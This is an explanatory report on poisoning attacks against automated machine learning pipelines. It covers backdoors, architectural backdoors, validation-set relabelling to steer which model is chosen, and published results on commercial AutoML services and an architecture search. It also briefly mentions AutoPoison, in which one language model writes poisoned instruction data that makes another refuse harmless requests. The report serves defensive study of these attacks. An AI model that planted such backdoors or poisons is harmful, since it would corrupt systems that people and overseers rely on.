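# Poisoning attacks through automated machine learning (AutoML), and human verification and dataset whitelisting as safeguards

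## What is an AutoML pipeline, and what does it mean to poison one?

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that tries different combinations of data preparation, model type and model settings, and keeps the combination that scores best. A person who builds a model by hand cleans the data, picks a type of model, adjusts its settings, tests the result and usually starts again several times. AutoML does much of this work automatically. *AutoML in Cybersecurity* (Saad, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes its main purpose as reducing manual work so that people with limited expertise can build models too. Microsoft, Google and IBM have offered AutoML products, and open-source tools such as AutoGluon and H2O do similar work on a user's own machine.

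A pipeline is the chain of programs that turns raw data into a working model. An attacker who tampers with the data can damage the model in any pipeline. In an AutoML pipeline, a search program also makes the design choices, so tampering can change which model it picks. If the pipeline is fully automatic, nobody has to approve that choice.

### The search loop

In the search loop, AutoML repeatedly proposes a candidate, trains it, scores it and uses the score to propose the next. The loop needs a search space, which is the set of options it can choose from, and two separate sets of labelled examples. It trains each candidate on the training set and scores it on the validation set. It keeps the validation set out of training because a model can memorise its training examples and would score too well on them.

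Take an imaginary online shop that sorts product photos into categories. Its training set holds 50,000 photos and its validation set another 1,000, most of which the shop's sellers uploaded and labelled themselves. The search space contains 200 candidate configurations. Each combines a way of preparing the photos, a design for a neural network (a model built from layers of simple arithmetic, whose adjustable numbers are its weights) and settings such as how fast the weights change during training. The pipeline rebuilds the classifier every week without a person in the loop. One rebuild runs as follows:

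1. The search program proposes a configuration from the 200.
2. It trains a network with that configuration on the 50,000 training photos.
3. It runs the trained network on the 1,000 validation photos and records the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse.
4. It uses the losses recorded so far to decide which configuration to try next.
5. When it has tried them all, it puts the network with the lowest validation loss into service.

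In symbols, with $C$ for the search space, $c$ for one configuration and $\theta$ for the weights:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c \in C} L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*(c), c) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(c) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{trn}}(\theta, c)$$

The right-hand part of the formula is ordinary training, which finds the weights with the lowest loss on the training set for a given configuration. The left-hand part is the search, which compares the trained candidates and keeps the configuration with the lowest loss on the validation set. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) gives this two-level formula for neural architecture search (NAS), the branch of AutoML that chooses a neural network's structure, but the same form covers a search over any kind of setting.

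Trying every candidate is feasible when there are 200, but NAS usually involves far more. Pang and colleagues used a search space in which each connection inside a small building block takes one of ten operations, so eight connections would allow 100 million combinations. DARTS, a widely used method, avoids testing these one at a time by running a weighted blend of all the operations on each connection. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent (small repeated steps that lower the loss) and at the end keeps the operation with the largest weight. DARTS also takes a single training step where the formula requires complete training, so the scores that guide its search come from partly trained networks. Other methods mutate the best candidates found so far or sample at random.

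AutoML tools automate less of the pipeline than the name suggests. Saad and colleagues tested eight open-source tools and found that most focus on choosing models and settings, and that data preparation is among the least mature parts. Only two of the eight, AutoKeras and AutoGluon, had built-in support for classifying images, so the shop would need one of those or a cloud service. They also list vulnerability to attackers as an open problem for AutoML in security work.

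In practice, antivirus makers do something similar to the weekly rebuild. They face roughly 560,000 new malware samples a day, according to an estimate cited in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), and have moved from manual analysis to pipelines that collect samples, extract their features and retrain automatically. According to the same paper, this automation creates a significant weakness in the data supply chain, because an attacker can feed malicious samples into the next version's training set.

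If the shop ranks candidates by accuracy, one validation photo changes a candidate's score by a tenth of a percentage point. A network whose true accuracy is 95% would score between about 93.6% and 96.4% on most random draws of 1,000 photos. Several of the 200 candidates can therefore come within a few photos of the top score, and the choice between them is partly luck even when nobody interferes.

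### What poisoning is

Data poisoning means changing or adding training or validation data in order to alter the resulting model. The textbook version concerns training data and a configuration that stays fixed. The attacker looks for a set of poisoned examples $P$ that makes the model as bad as possible on the test data, knowing that the victim will train on the clean and poisoned examples together:

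$$\max_{P} \; L_{\text{tst}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{trn} \cup P}(\theta)$$

Pang and colleagues give an equivalent formula but call it "model poisoning". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, lists data poisoning and model poisoning separately.

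The formula describes an attacker who wants the model to fail in general. Security researchers call this an availability attack, because it makes the model useless to the people who rely on it. An integrity attack aims to cause specific errors chosen by the attacker without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. In the shop, an availability attack might drag accuracy down from 95% to 70%, while an integrity attack might get one seller's counterfeit chargers into the category for approved electronics and leave overall accuracy at 95%. The validation score would reveal the fall to 70%, unless the attacker had also tampered with the validation photos, but it probably wouldn't reveal the misfiled chargers.

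In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested availability attacks on five learning methods that update continuously as records arrive, using data from a network of internet-connected devices. When they replaced the labels of 40% of the training records with wrong ones, the accuracy of one method, Leveraging Bagging, fell from 0.898 to 0.191. The accuracy of another, the Hoeffding Tree, stayed at 0.942, but its precision and F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) match those of a model that gives every record the more common of two labels. The tree seems to have learned very little from the clean data, which left little for the poisoning to damage. Accuracy alone can therefore make poisoning look more or less harmful than it is, and it is the only measure the shop's pipeline uses.

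The two main forms of integrity attack are targeted attacks and backdoors. A targeted attack causes an error on one input that the attacker chose beforehand and does not alter. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), changing 0.1% of the training images, all photos of Labrador retrievers, made a Google Cloud AutoML model misclassify a chosen photo of an otter. A backdoor is more flexible because its hidden behaviour appears on any input containing the attacker's trigger, such as a small coloured square in the corner of a photo. The model gives photos with the square the attacker's label and labels other photos correctly. Pang and colleagues write the backdoor objective as a sum of two losses, one for correct answers on ordinary inputs and one for the attacker's answer on inputs with the trigger, with a constant to balance them. Neither form needs much poisoned data. *Provably effective detection of effective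 data poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises earlier experiments that reached success rates near 98% by poisoning as little as 0.1% of a dataset, which would be 50 of the shop's 50,000 photos.

Most backdoors are stored in a network's trained weights. An architectural backdoor is instead built into the network's structure, for example as an extra branch that stays inactive until the input contains the trigger. Retraining the network on clean data does not remove it.

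Poisoned examples also differ in how they look to a person. A dirty-label poison carries a wrong label, such as a photo of a kettle filed under shoes. A clean-label poison has a label that looks correct, because the attacker subtly altered only the content. The term doesn't specify the attacker's goal, so Vassilev and colleagues list clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity. Clean-label poisons are harder to make than dirty-label ones, because each photo has to pass as an ordinary kettle and still do its damage. According to *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), dirty-label attacks are relevant where the victim takes in user data automatically, without manual inspection. The shop's weekly rebuild works this way, so an attacker there may not need clean labels.

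### What an attacker might control

The harm an attacker can do depends largely on which part of the pipeline they can reach. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes three routes into the search itself: altering the score so that backdoor-friendly designs rank higher, planting a harmful building block in the search space, and compromising the AutoML code so that it adds such a block to every candidate. The table lists these alongside the routes that run through data.

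| What the attacker controls | How this could happen in the shop | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A seller uploads mislabelled or subtly altered photos | Lower accuracy, a targeted error or a backdoor in the weights; possibly a different winning configuration, since all 200 candidates train on the same photos |
| Validation data | Someone changes labels or photos among the 1,000 | A different ranking of candidates whose weights the attacker never touched; cover for damage done in the training set |
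| Search space | An outside contributor adds a network block to a library that supplies the options | An architectural backdoor, if a candidate with the harmful block scores best |
| Scoring rule or search code | An insider or a compromised software package alters the program | A search that steers towards designs with a backdoor, or one that puts the harmful block into every design |
| Fetched datasets and models | Someone publishes a dataset or a ready-trained model that the pipeline downloads | Everything that access to training data allows, without an account at the shop; a downloaded model may already contain a backdoor |

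The routes require very different kinds of access. Anyone with a seller's account can upload a photo, but changing the scoring rule takes access to the shop's software or to a package it depends on. The last row applies only to pipelines that fetch their own inputs, which are newer than the kind the shop uses.

Validation data deserves more attention than its size suggests. Each validation photo accounts for one thousandth of the score that decides the winner, while each training photo accounts for one fifty-thousandth of the training loss, so a validation photo has fifty times as much weight in its own calculation. An attacker with access to one set often has access to the other. If the shop pools all 51,000 photos before drawing the validation set at random, and an attacker slips 500 bad photos into the pool, about ten of them will land in the validation set on average. Those ten can change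 the measured accuracy by up to one percentage point, which may well exceed the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up.

An attacker can exploit the search itself and leave the data alone. *The Dark Side of AutoML* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack, EVAS, that uses NAS to find network structures with built-in backdoors. Because EVAS neither pollutes the training data nor changes the weights, it evades defences that rely on inspecting either.

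### The meaning and origin of "auto-poisoning"

In this report, auto-poisoning means poisoning that takes effect through the choices of an AutoML search loop. The term is used for convenience and is not established in the research literature in this sense. Childress and colleagues, whose survey covers the subject most directly, instead write of "AutoML/NAS-based backdoors", a "poisoned search space" and "reward-function poisoning". No earlier paper has been found that coins or defines "auto-poisoning" for attacks on AutoML, and the term's origin is unknown.

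The idea of poisoning an AutoML pipeline is older than the term. Pang and colleagues described their 2021 paper as, to their knowledge, the first study of the risks that NAS, and AutoML in general, might bring. EVAS followed in 2023. The field is still small. In October 2026, Nwokoye and colleagues called the security of continuously updating AutoML pipelines against poisoning "sparsely studied".

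What sets auto-poisoning apart is the route by which the harm arrives, and a comparison can make that precise. Call the configuration that the search would pick from untouched inputs $c_0$, and the one it picks after the attack $c_P$. Now train both on whatever data the attacker left behind and measure the harm $H$ in each resulting model, whether that is lost accuracy or the success rate of a backdoor. The part of the harm that came through the search is

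$$H(c_P) - H(c_0)$$

If 50 poisoned photos plant a backdoor that works equally well in both models, the difference is zero and the attack was ordinary data poisoning. If a contributor instead plants a harmful block in the search space and the search selects it, the model built with $c_0$ is harmless, so all of the harm came from the choice of configuration. Mixed cases are possible, since poisoned photos could plant a weak backdoor and also make the search favor a configuration in which it works better. The difference can be negative if the search selects a configuration that resists the poison.

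By this standard, several well-known attacks on AutoML systems have not been shown to be auto-poisoning, because they used AutoML only as the trainer. In *MetaPoison* (2020), a team uploaded poisoned pictures to Google Cloud AutoML and trained 20 models, two for each of ten bird photos that the attack was meant to get misclassified. Customers could upload a dataset, limit the training time and choose how fast the finished model should respond, but the service hid the training method and the architecture. The attack worked despite this secrecy. However, the poison was aimed at the weights, and outsiders could not see which architecture the service had chosen, so they could not tell whether the poison also changed that choice. The otter experiment used the same service and has the same limitation. Nwokoye and colleagues tested each of their five learning methods separately, so their results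 compare the methods under attack but do not show which one a search would have picked.

The other source of confusion is the prefix "auto", which in several papers means that a machine generates the poison. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced AutoPoison, a pipeline in which one language model writes poisoned training examples for another. The victim is a model undergoing instruction tuning, which is further training on sample instructions and responses, and the poisoned examples push it to mention a brand name or to refuse harmless requests. The machine-written poison was more fluent than the hand-made versions, by a standard measure of how predictable a text is. The pipeline has no search loop. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, use the term "auto-poisoning pipeline"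 for a method by Zhou and colleagues that also generates poisoned instruction data, so a reader who searches for the term will find this meaning first. Automatically generated poison could also be used to attack an AutoML pipeline, but how the poison is made is independent of how it causes harm.

A related term, "self-poisoning", involves no attacker. Bohacek (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, uses it for the decay of an image generator retrained on its own output. In those experiments, the pictures became badly distorted even when only 3% of the retraining images came from the model itself.

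### Two safeguards

Human verification means that a person must approve data, options or a finished model before the pipeline may use them. In the shop, an employee might check a sample of each week's new photos and approve the winning network. However, *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* warns that an engineer looking through a large image collection would likely miss the tampering, although its authors knew of no direct study of this.

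A dataset whitelist, or allowlist, is a list of the only datasets a pipeline may load. The shop could restrict its pipeline to its own photo archive and one public collection. The protection would then depend on whether the list specifies only the datasets' names or also their exact contents.

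## Does the search filter poisoned data out or pass it on?

An AutoML search keeps the candidate with the best validation score, so it can discard poisoned models only when the poison lowers some candidates' scores more than others'. All 200 of the shop's candidates train on the same photos, so all of them are exposed to the poison. A targeted poison or a backdoor also leaves the score almost unchanged, so the search can't use the score to identify the candidates it affects most.

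### Why a high validation score misses a targeted poison

Validation accuracy is the share of validation examples that a model labels correctly. Suppose an attacker wants the shop's classifier to accept one particular photo of a counterfeit charger. That photo isn't among the 1,000 validation photos, because the attacker will upload it only after the model is in service. A model that mislabels this photo but otherwise behaves like a clean one therefore gets the same validation score. Even if the photo were in the validation set, the error would lower the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is less than the chance differences between the best candidates' scores.

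*MetaPoison* compared the validation accuracy of 72 networks trained on clean images, 72 trained on a set with 0.5% of the images poisoned and 72 trained on a set with 5% poisoned. Accuracy levelled off at about 80% in all three groups, and the curves looked the same throughout training. The paper also tracked a loss on the target, a photo of a bird that the attacker wanted the network to call a dog. This loss is above zero when the network recognises the bird and below zero when the attack works. It ended near 12 for the clean networks, around zero at 0.5% poison and near −6 at 5%. The loss clearly differed between the groups, but the victim would need to know which photo to test.

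Validation also misses backdoors, because ordinary validation photos don't contain the trigger. If a random split puts some of the attacker's relabelled photos into the validation set, a model with the backdoor scores slightly higher, because the attacker's labels count as correct there.

### MetaPoison and Google Cloud AutoML

The main test of a targeted poison on a commercial AutoML service is the 2020 experiment with Google Cloud AutoML. The attack behind it has the same two levels as the general poisoning formula given earlier, but the attacker adjusts the poisoned images to make the victim's trained network mislabel one target:

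$$X_p^* = \arg\min_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta^*(X_p)\big)$$

Here $X_p$ is the set of poisoned images, $x_t$ is the target photo, and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the label the attacker wants it to receive. The victim ends up with the weights $\theta^*(X_p)$, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when a network with those weights labels $x_t$ as $y_{\text{adv}}$.

Solving this exactly would mean repeating the victim's whole training run for every small change to the images. *MetaPoison* instead simulates only two training steps and averages the result over 24 networks at different stages of training. The averaging matters for an attack on AutoML because the attacker doesn't know the starting weights or design of the network the service will train. Crafting 500 poisoned images took about six hours on a graphics processor.

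The team first tried the attack on their own networks using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. With 1% of the training images poisoned, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Validation accuracy barely changed until the poisoned share reached 10%. Poisons crafted on one architecture often worked on another. Those crafted on ResNet20 succeeded 85% of the time against VGG13, but those crafted on VGG13 succeeded only 26% of the time against ResNet20.

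For the Google test, the team reused poisoned dog pictures crafted on ResNet20, mixed them into CIFAR-10 and uploaded the dataset. An attack counted as successful only if the finished model classified the target bird as a dog. With as few as 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set, the success rate was above 15%, with little effect on validation accuracy. Each of the 20 models accounts for five percentage points, so a rate just above 15% means about four successes. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly lie between 8% and 42%, and the uncertainty is larger still because each bird was the target for two of the models.

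Most of the attacks on Google's service failed, but it did not reliably block the poison. It is unknown why most attacks failed. The service may have chosen an architecture on which the poison worked badly, or it may have randomly cropped and flipped the images during training, which reduced the success rate from 95% to 76% in the team's own tests. Nobody compared the service with a fixed network trained under the same conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether the search itself helped.

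Another result suggests that randomly removing some of the poisoned images would do little to weaken the attack. The team varied the number of poisoned images by drawing subsets from one batch of 5,000 poisoned dog images. In a separate check against one target bird, 500 images drawn this way worked better than 500 crafted as a complete set. An AutoML tool that sets aside part of the uploaded data for validation would remove some poisoned images from training, but the rest could still poison the model.

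### Later tests and the service's successor

In its otter experiment, *Witches' Brew* tested the same Google service with a different attack and a much larger dataset, ImageNet, which has over a million training photos. The new attack could poison ImageNet in less than four hours on a graphics processor, while the paper estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days. In five runs with one poisoned dataset, the attacker's label was always among the model's five most likely answers, but it was the top answer only once.

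A system that acts on the top answer would therefore have made the intended error in one run out of five. This is similar to the earlier result, although five runs with a single target are too few to estimate the true rate reliably. This test also allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, compared with 8 levels and a slight colour shift in MetaPoison, so the changes may have been easier to see. The first paper's five authors all worked on the second as well, so the second isn't an independent confirmation.

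The choice of architecture can weaken a poison by accident. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, built a benchmark that compares poisoning attacks under the same conditions. On this benchmark, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the *Witches' Brew* attack had the following success rates:

| Networks used to craft the poison | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: MobileNet-V2 | Victim: VGG11 |
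|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Six networks, two of each design | 49% | 38% | 35% |

A search that chose VGG11 would have avoided most of the harm from the poison in the top row. Choosing VGG11 would have helped much less if the attacker had prepared for all three architectures. Accuracy does not show which architectures resist the poison, so a search that ranks by accuracy would find the safer one only by chance.

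Nobody can now repeat either experiment on the original service. According to Google Cloud's list of discontinued products, Google deprecated the old AutoML Vision in January 2023, shut it down on 31 July 2024 and directed users to its successor, Vertex AI. There appears to be no published repeat of the image tests on Vertex AI.

However, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (*CatBack*, 2025) tested a backdoor on Vertex AI's AutoML service for tables. Their trigger is a fixed shift in the values of a row, which they extended to categories such as occupation by converting the categories to numbers. They applied the shift to 2% of the training rows in five public datasets and changed those rows' labels to the one they wanted, which makes these dirty-label poisons, unlike the altered dogs.

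| Dataset | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoned training | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.31% | 87.21% | 98.11% |
| Bank marketing | 86.18% | 87.86% | 96.99% |
| Forest cover type | 96.19% | 97.33% | 100% |
| Credit card fraud | 99.95% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Higgs boson | 76.97% | 76.63% | 100% |

In three of the five cases, the poisoned model was more accurate on ordinary rows, so a customer who trained both versions and kept the one with the better score would have kept the backdoor. Vertex AI gave no warning about the data or the model, although Tajalli and colleagues list outlier detection among its automated steps. They tried two common outlier detectors themselves. One, Isolation Forest, flagged 520 rows of the census data, none of which was among the 520 poisoned rows.

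The backdoor probably did not depend on which model Vertex AI chose. Tajalli and colleagues designed a trigger with TabNet, a neural network, and planted it in data for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The trigger worked on at least 97% of the rows containing it in every dataset. If the harm is about the same for every configuration, the search only passes it on, and the attack is ordinary data poisoning by the standard set out earlier.

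These near-perfect results come from a setting that favours the attacker. In the main experiments the attacker could see all the training data. When the attacker had only a tenth of it, success on the bank dataset fell to between 52% and 83%. In the credit card test, a simple count would also reveal that the labels had changed. Only about 0.2% of the transactions are labelled as fraud, so relabelling 2% of all rows as fraud makes that label roughly ten times as common.

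### Streaming AutoML for device networks

An availability attack is easier for a search to detect because it lowers the ordinary score. In their October 2026 study of such attacks, Nwokoye and colleagues used a pipeline that automatically fills in missing values, rescales the data, drops features that add little, and then trains five continuously updating learners on IoTID20, a public dataset.

The team attacked the training records in two ways. Label flipping gives some records wrong labels, and noise injection shifts every feature of the chosen records by up to 10% of its range but keeps the labels. The team trained an ordinary version of each learner and an "adversarially trained" version, which also learns from extra records altered by the same kind of attack. The table gives each version's accuracy with 0%, 40% and 100% of the training records poisoned, in that order.

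| Learner | Label flips, ordinary | Label flips, adversarially trained | Noise, ordinary | Noise, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.942 / 0.942 / 0.058 | 0.058 / 0.058 / 0.058 | 0.942 / 0.905 / 0.942 | 0.686 / 0.718 / 0.721 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 0.898 / 0.191 / 0.058 | 0.429 / 0.296 / 0.543 | 0.894 / 0.607 / 0.942 | 0.948 / 0.904 / 0.936 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 0.936 / 0.286 / 0.055 | 0.112 / 0.153 / 0.906 | 0.942 / 0.892 / 0.934 | 0.923 / 0.933 / 0.943 |
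| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 0.942 / 0.942 / 0.058 | 0.942 / 0.058 / 0.703 | 0.942 / 0.942 / 0.942 | 0.855 / 0.891 / 0.803 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 0.942 / 0.839 / 0.058 | 0.123 / 0.076 / 0.058 | 0.942 / 0.981 / 0.942 | 0.946 / 0.942 / 0.942 |

An accuracy of 0.942 appears often, usually with a precision of 0.888 and an F1 score of 0.914. A model that always predicts the more common label would get these scores if the share of records with that label, $p$, were just above 0.942. Its accuracy would be $p$, and its precision and F1, averaged over both labels in proportion to their frequency, would be $p^2$ and $2p^2/(1+p)$. Seven of the ten results for ordinary learners without an attack match all three figures, so most of the learners were probably of little use even before any attack.

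The same arithmetic explains the accuracy of 0.058, which is what a model scores if it always predicts the rarer label. With only two labels, flipping all of them teaches a learner the opposite of the truth, so a tree that previously gave every record the common label now gives every record the rare one.

The adversarially trained versions often do badly even without an attack. In the label-flip test, adding the defence reduces Streaming Random Patches' score on clean data from 0.936 to 0.112, and Adaptive Random Forest's from 0.942 to 0.123. This may be because the defence adds mislabelled records of its own.

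Nwokoye and colleagues nevertheless name Streaming Random Patches as the most robust defended learner against label flips, because it reaches 0.906 when all the labels are wrong. The defence may be flipping the attacker's labels back to their correct values. This would fit the scores of 0.112 with no poison and 0.906 with full poison, which add up to about 1, but it doesn't explain the results for the two Hoeffding trees. A defence that works only when every label is wrong has little practical use.

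The study also tested drift detectors, which raise an alarm when a model's pattern of errors changes, but the alarms barely helped in finding poisoned records. The most sensitive detector raised 13 alarms for the ordinary Hoeffding Tree on clean data and the same number with 40% of the labels flipped. None of the alarms in the label-flip tests coincided with a flipped record. With noise in 40% of the records, one of the 24 alarms for Leveraging Bagging coincided with a noisy record.

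The large drops for Leveraging Bagging and Streaming Random Patches are reasonable evidence that random label flips can ruin some streaming learners. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because the study used one dataset and did not compare repeated runs. Adaptive Random Forest scored highest, at 0.981, when 40% of its training records contained noise, which suggests that chance or some quirk of the set-up affects the scores. The results also do not show that a search would filter out the damage. With 40% of the labels flipped, ranking the ordinary learners by accuracy would put the two Hoeffding trees first, even though both appear to give every record the same label.

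### Malware pipelines that retrain on new files

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, from May 2026, simulates an antivirus maker's pipeline that labels new files automatically and retrains a malware detector on them. The detector is a LightGBM model, another method based on decision trees. It scores each file and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

The researchers altered malicious programs, without breaking them, by adding two kinds of harmless-looking material: entries in the list of outside functions that a program uses (imports) and blocks of content from benign programs (sections). They then assumed that the pipeline's automatic labelling marked the altered files as benign, retrained the detector once and tested it on separate, correctly labelled files. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector catches.

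| Additions per file | Poisoned share | Recall | False alarm rate | ROC AUC | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0.947 | 0.032 | 0.992 | 0.597 |
| 2 imports | 2.85% | 0.860 | 0.009 | 0.992 | 0.794 |
| 2 sections | 5.81% | 0.934 | 0.021 | 0.993 | 0.674 |
| 2 imports, 2 sections | 5.24% | 0.935 | 0.021 | 0.993 | 0.678 |
| 5 imports, 5 sections | 6.68% | 0.930 | 0.019 | 0.992 | 0.701 |
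| 8 imports, 8 sections | 6.73% | 0.931 | 0.020 | 0.992 | 0.700 |

The smallest changes did the most harm, even though they added the smallest share of poisoned data. Out of every 1,000 malicious files, the detector missed about 53 before the attack and 140 after it. When the researchers gave the altered files their correct labels, performance stayed stable, so the damage came from the wrong labels and not from the alterations alone.

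An AutoML search that ranks candidates by ROC AUC could overlook this, because the ROC AUC column barely changes. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. The detector still ranked files almost as well as before, but its threshold rose from 0.597 to 0.794, so it raised fewer false alarms and missed more malware. A likely cause is that the mislabelled malware counted as benign when the pipeline set the threshold, although the study did not test this. Resetting the threshold on trusted files might therefore undo much of the damage. Ranking by accuracy would have shown a difference, because accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.6%.

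The study did not include an AutoML search, and it used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of retraining. It tested a filter that checks files before they enter the training set. Three models examine different features of each file, and the pipeline accepts the file only if all three agree. The filter stopped 95.6% of the files with eight imports and eight sections, and one of the three models, which examines file structure, caught 94.2% on its own. The filter also rejected 15.5% of the clean data. The paper does not report a comparable percentage for the files with two added imports, which had done the most damage.

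## Can poisoned data change what the search chooses?

Poisoned data can change which configuration a search picks. The most direct method is altering a few labels in the validation set, because the search uses that set to compare candidates. Poisoning the training data has had a weaker effect in published tests, and in one set of experiments the search offset part of the damage by choosing a more conservative model.

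### Relabelling a few validation photos

Suppose the shop ranks its candidates by accuracy. Of the 1,000 validation photos, candidate A classifies 910 correctly and candidate B classifies 900 correctly. An attacker who can edit the validation labels picks a photo that A gets right and B gets wrong, and changes its label to B's answer. A's score falls by one and B's rises by one, so the gap narrows from ten to eight.

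| Photos relabelled | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 910 | 900 | A |
| 3 | 907 | 903 | A |
| 5 | 905 | 905 | Tie |
| 6 | 904 | 906 | B |

Relabeling six photos, or 0.6% of the validation set, is enough to get B deployed, although neither network has changed. If B trails by $g$ photos, the attacker has to relabel more than $g/2$ photos.

Ranking by loss can give a single photo more influence. The usual loss for classifiers penalizes a confident wrong answer far more than a hesitant one. If A gives the original label a probability of 99% and the new label 0.1%, changing the label raises A's loss on that photo from 0.01 to 6.9.

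To succeed with only six photos, the attacker must know which photos are in the validation set and what both candidates predict for them. An insider with access to the search logs might know both. An outsider could train copies of A and B on similar photos, but the copies' predictions would sometimes differ from the originals', so the attacker would have to relabel more photos. Someone who knows where A is right and B is wrong, but not what B predicts, may narrow the gap by only one correct prediction per photo and need to relabel eleven. Relabelling 100 random photos would achieve almost nothing, because A would lose about 91 correct predictions and B about 90.

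A search with many candidates makes the attack easier because the leaders' scores are often closer than in this example. If the runner-up trails by one photo, the attacker has to relabel only one. An attacker who would accept any of several weak candidates can promote whichever is closest to the lead. Promoting one particular candidate is harder because it has to beat every rival, and the rivals make different mistakes. But relabelling eleven photos that B got wrong to match B's answers would be enough to beat any number of rivals that score 910 or less, as long as none of them shares B's mistakes on those photos.

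The direct loss in accuracy is small, because six relabelled photos can only promote a candidate that trails by at most 11, or 1.1 percentage points of measured accuracy. The attack is more dangerous if B has a weakness that accuracy doesn't reveal, such as a harmful block planted among the search options. B might also be easier to poison. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, ResNet-18 was far more vulnerable to one poison than VGG11, so an attacker who had also poisoned the training photos would gain a lot by steering the search towards ResNet-18.

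### Poisoning an architecture search

An attacker who can alter only the training data has less control over the ranking, because the poison has to change how well the candidates learn. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoned training data could make DARTS, the architecture search described earlier, choose a worse network.

DARTS designs a small building block called a cell and stacks copies of it to form the network. Each cell has four internal nodes, which can take data from one another and from the two preceding cells. For each connection, the search has eight options: four kinds of convolution, which detect local patterns such as edges; two kinds of pooling, which summarise neighbouring values; a skip connection, which passes the data on unchanged; and no connection at all. Together these allow about $10^{18}$ architectures. The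 blend on each connection has this form:

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o'} \exp\big(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)} \, o(x)$$

Here $x$ is the data that passes between nodes $i$ and $j$, $o$ is one of the operations, and $\alpha$ is that operation's score. The fraction turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. After 50 passes through the data, DARTS fixes the architecture and trains it from scratch for 600 passes.

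The team ran the search on poisoned images but trained the final network on clean ones. The poisoned images therefore had no direct effect on the network's weights, and any lost accuracy must come from the architecture the search chose. The experiment thus tests auto-poisoning directly. A company would be in a similar position if it ran the search on images scraped from the web and then trained the chosen architecture on its own curated data.

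To find out how bad the result could get, the team first ran DARTS in reverse on clean CIFAR-10 images, so that it raised the loss instead of lowering it. The resulting architectures averaged 93.46% accuracy over five runs, compared with 97.20% for the ordinary search and an average of 96.88% for five architectures picked at random. The worst architecture had no convolutions in its main type of cell and consisted almost entirely of pooling. The best one from the original DARTS study had four convolutions.

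These baselines limit what any poison could achieve in this test. Even the reversed search lost only 3.74 percentage points, since most architectures in this search space seem to learn CIFAR-10 well from clean data. However, the ordinary search beat random choice by just 0.32 points, so a small loss can cancel its benefit.

The worst architecture gave the team a target for the poison, which was to make the search turn away from convolutions. For a poisoned image $x$ with its correct label $y$, they minimised

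$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \sum_{i,j} \sum_{o} s_o \, \frac{\partial L(x, y)}{\partial \alpha_o^{(i,j)}}$$

where $s_o$ is $-1$ if the operation is a convolution and $+1$ otherwise. The last factor is the gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as the operation's score rises. Gradient descent lowers a score when its gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative. Minimising the sum pushes the gradients for convolutions up and the others down, so a search step on the poisoned image should favour pooling and skip connections.

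The attacker in this test knew the search method and its options in detail. The team picked training images at random and adjusted their pixels over 250 rounds, by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, without changing the labels. They crafted one version of the poisons against a single DARTS network and another against six networks from different stages of the search, to make the second version less dependent on one set of weights. For comparison, they tried random noise within the same pixel limit and random label flips.

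The table gives the accuracy of the architectures that DARTS chose, averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Type of poison | 1% (500 images) | 5% (2,500 images) | 10% (5,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted against one network | 97.03 ± 0.20 | 97.26 ± 0.16 | 97.12 ± 0.11 |
| Crafted against six networks | 97.07 ± 0.06 | 97.07 ± 0.18 | 97.18 ± 0.15 |
| Random noise | 97.15 ± 0.19 | 97.19 ± 0.04 | 97.06 ± 0.09 |
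| Random label flips | 97.05 ± 0.09 | 96.20 ± 0.46 | 96.37 ± 0.47 |

The crafted poisons had no clear effect. Their results stayed close to the clean search's 97.20% and were no worse than those for random noise. Label flips also did little at 1%, but at 5% they lowered accuracy to 96.20%, one point below the clean search and 0.68 points below choosing an architecture at random. Doubling the flips to 10% did no further harm. Accuracy was then 96.37%, and its difference from the 5% result is well within the variation between runs. That variation was larger than in any other test, which suggests that wrong labels make the search unstable.

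### Why random labels did more than crafted poisons

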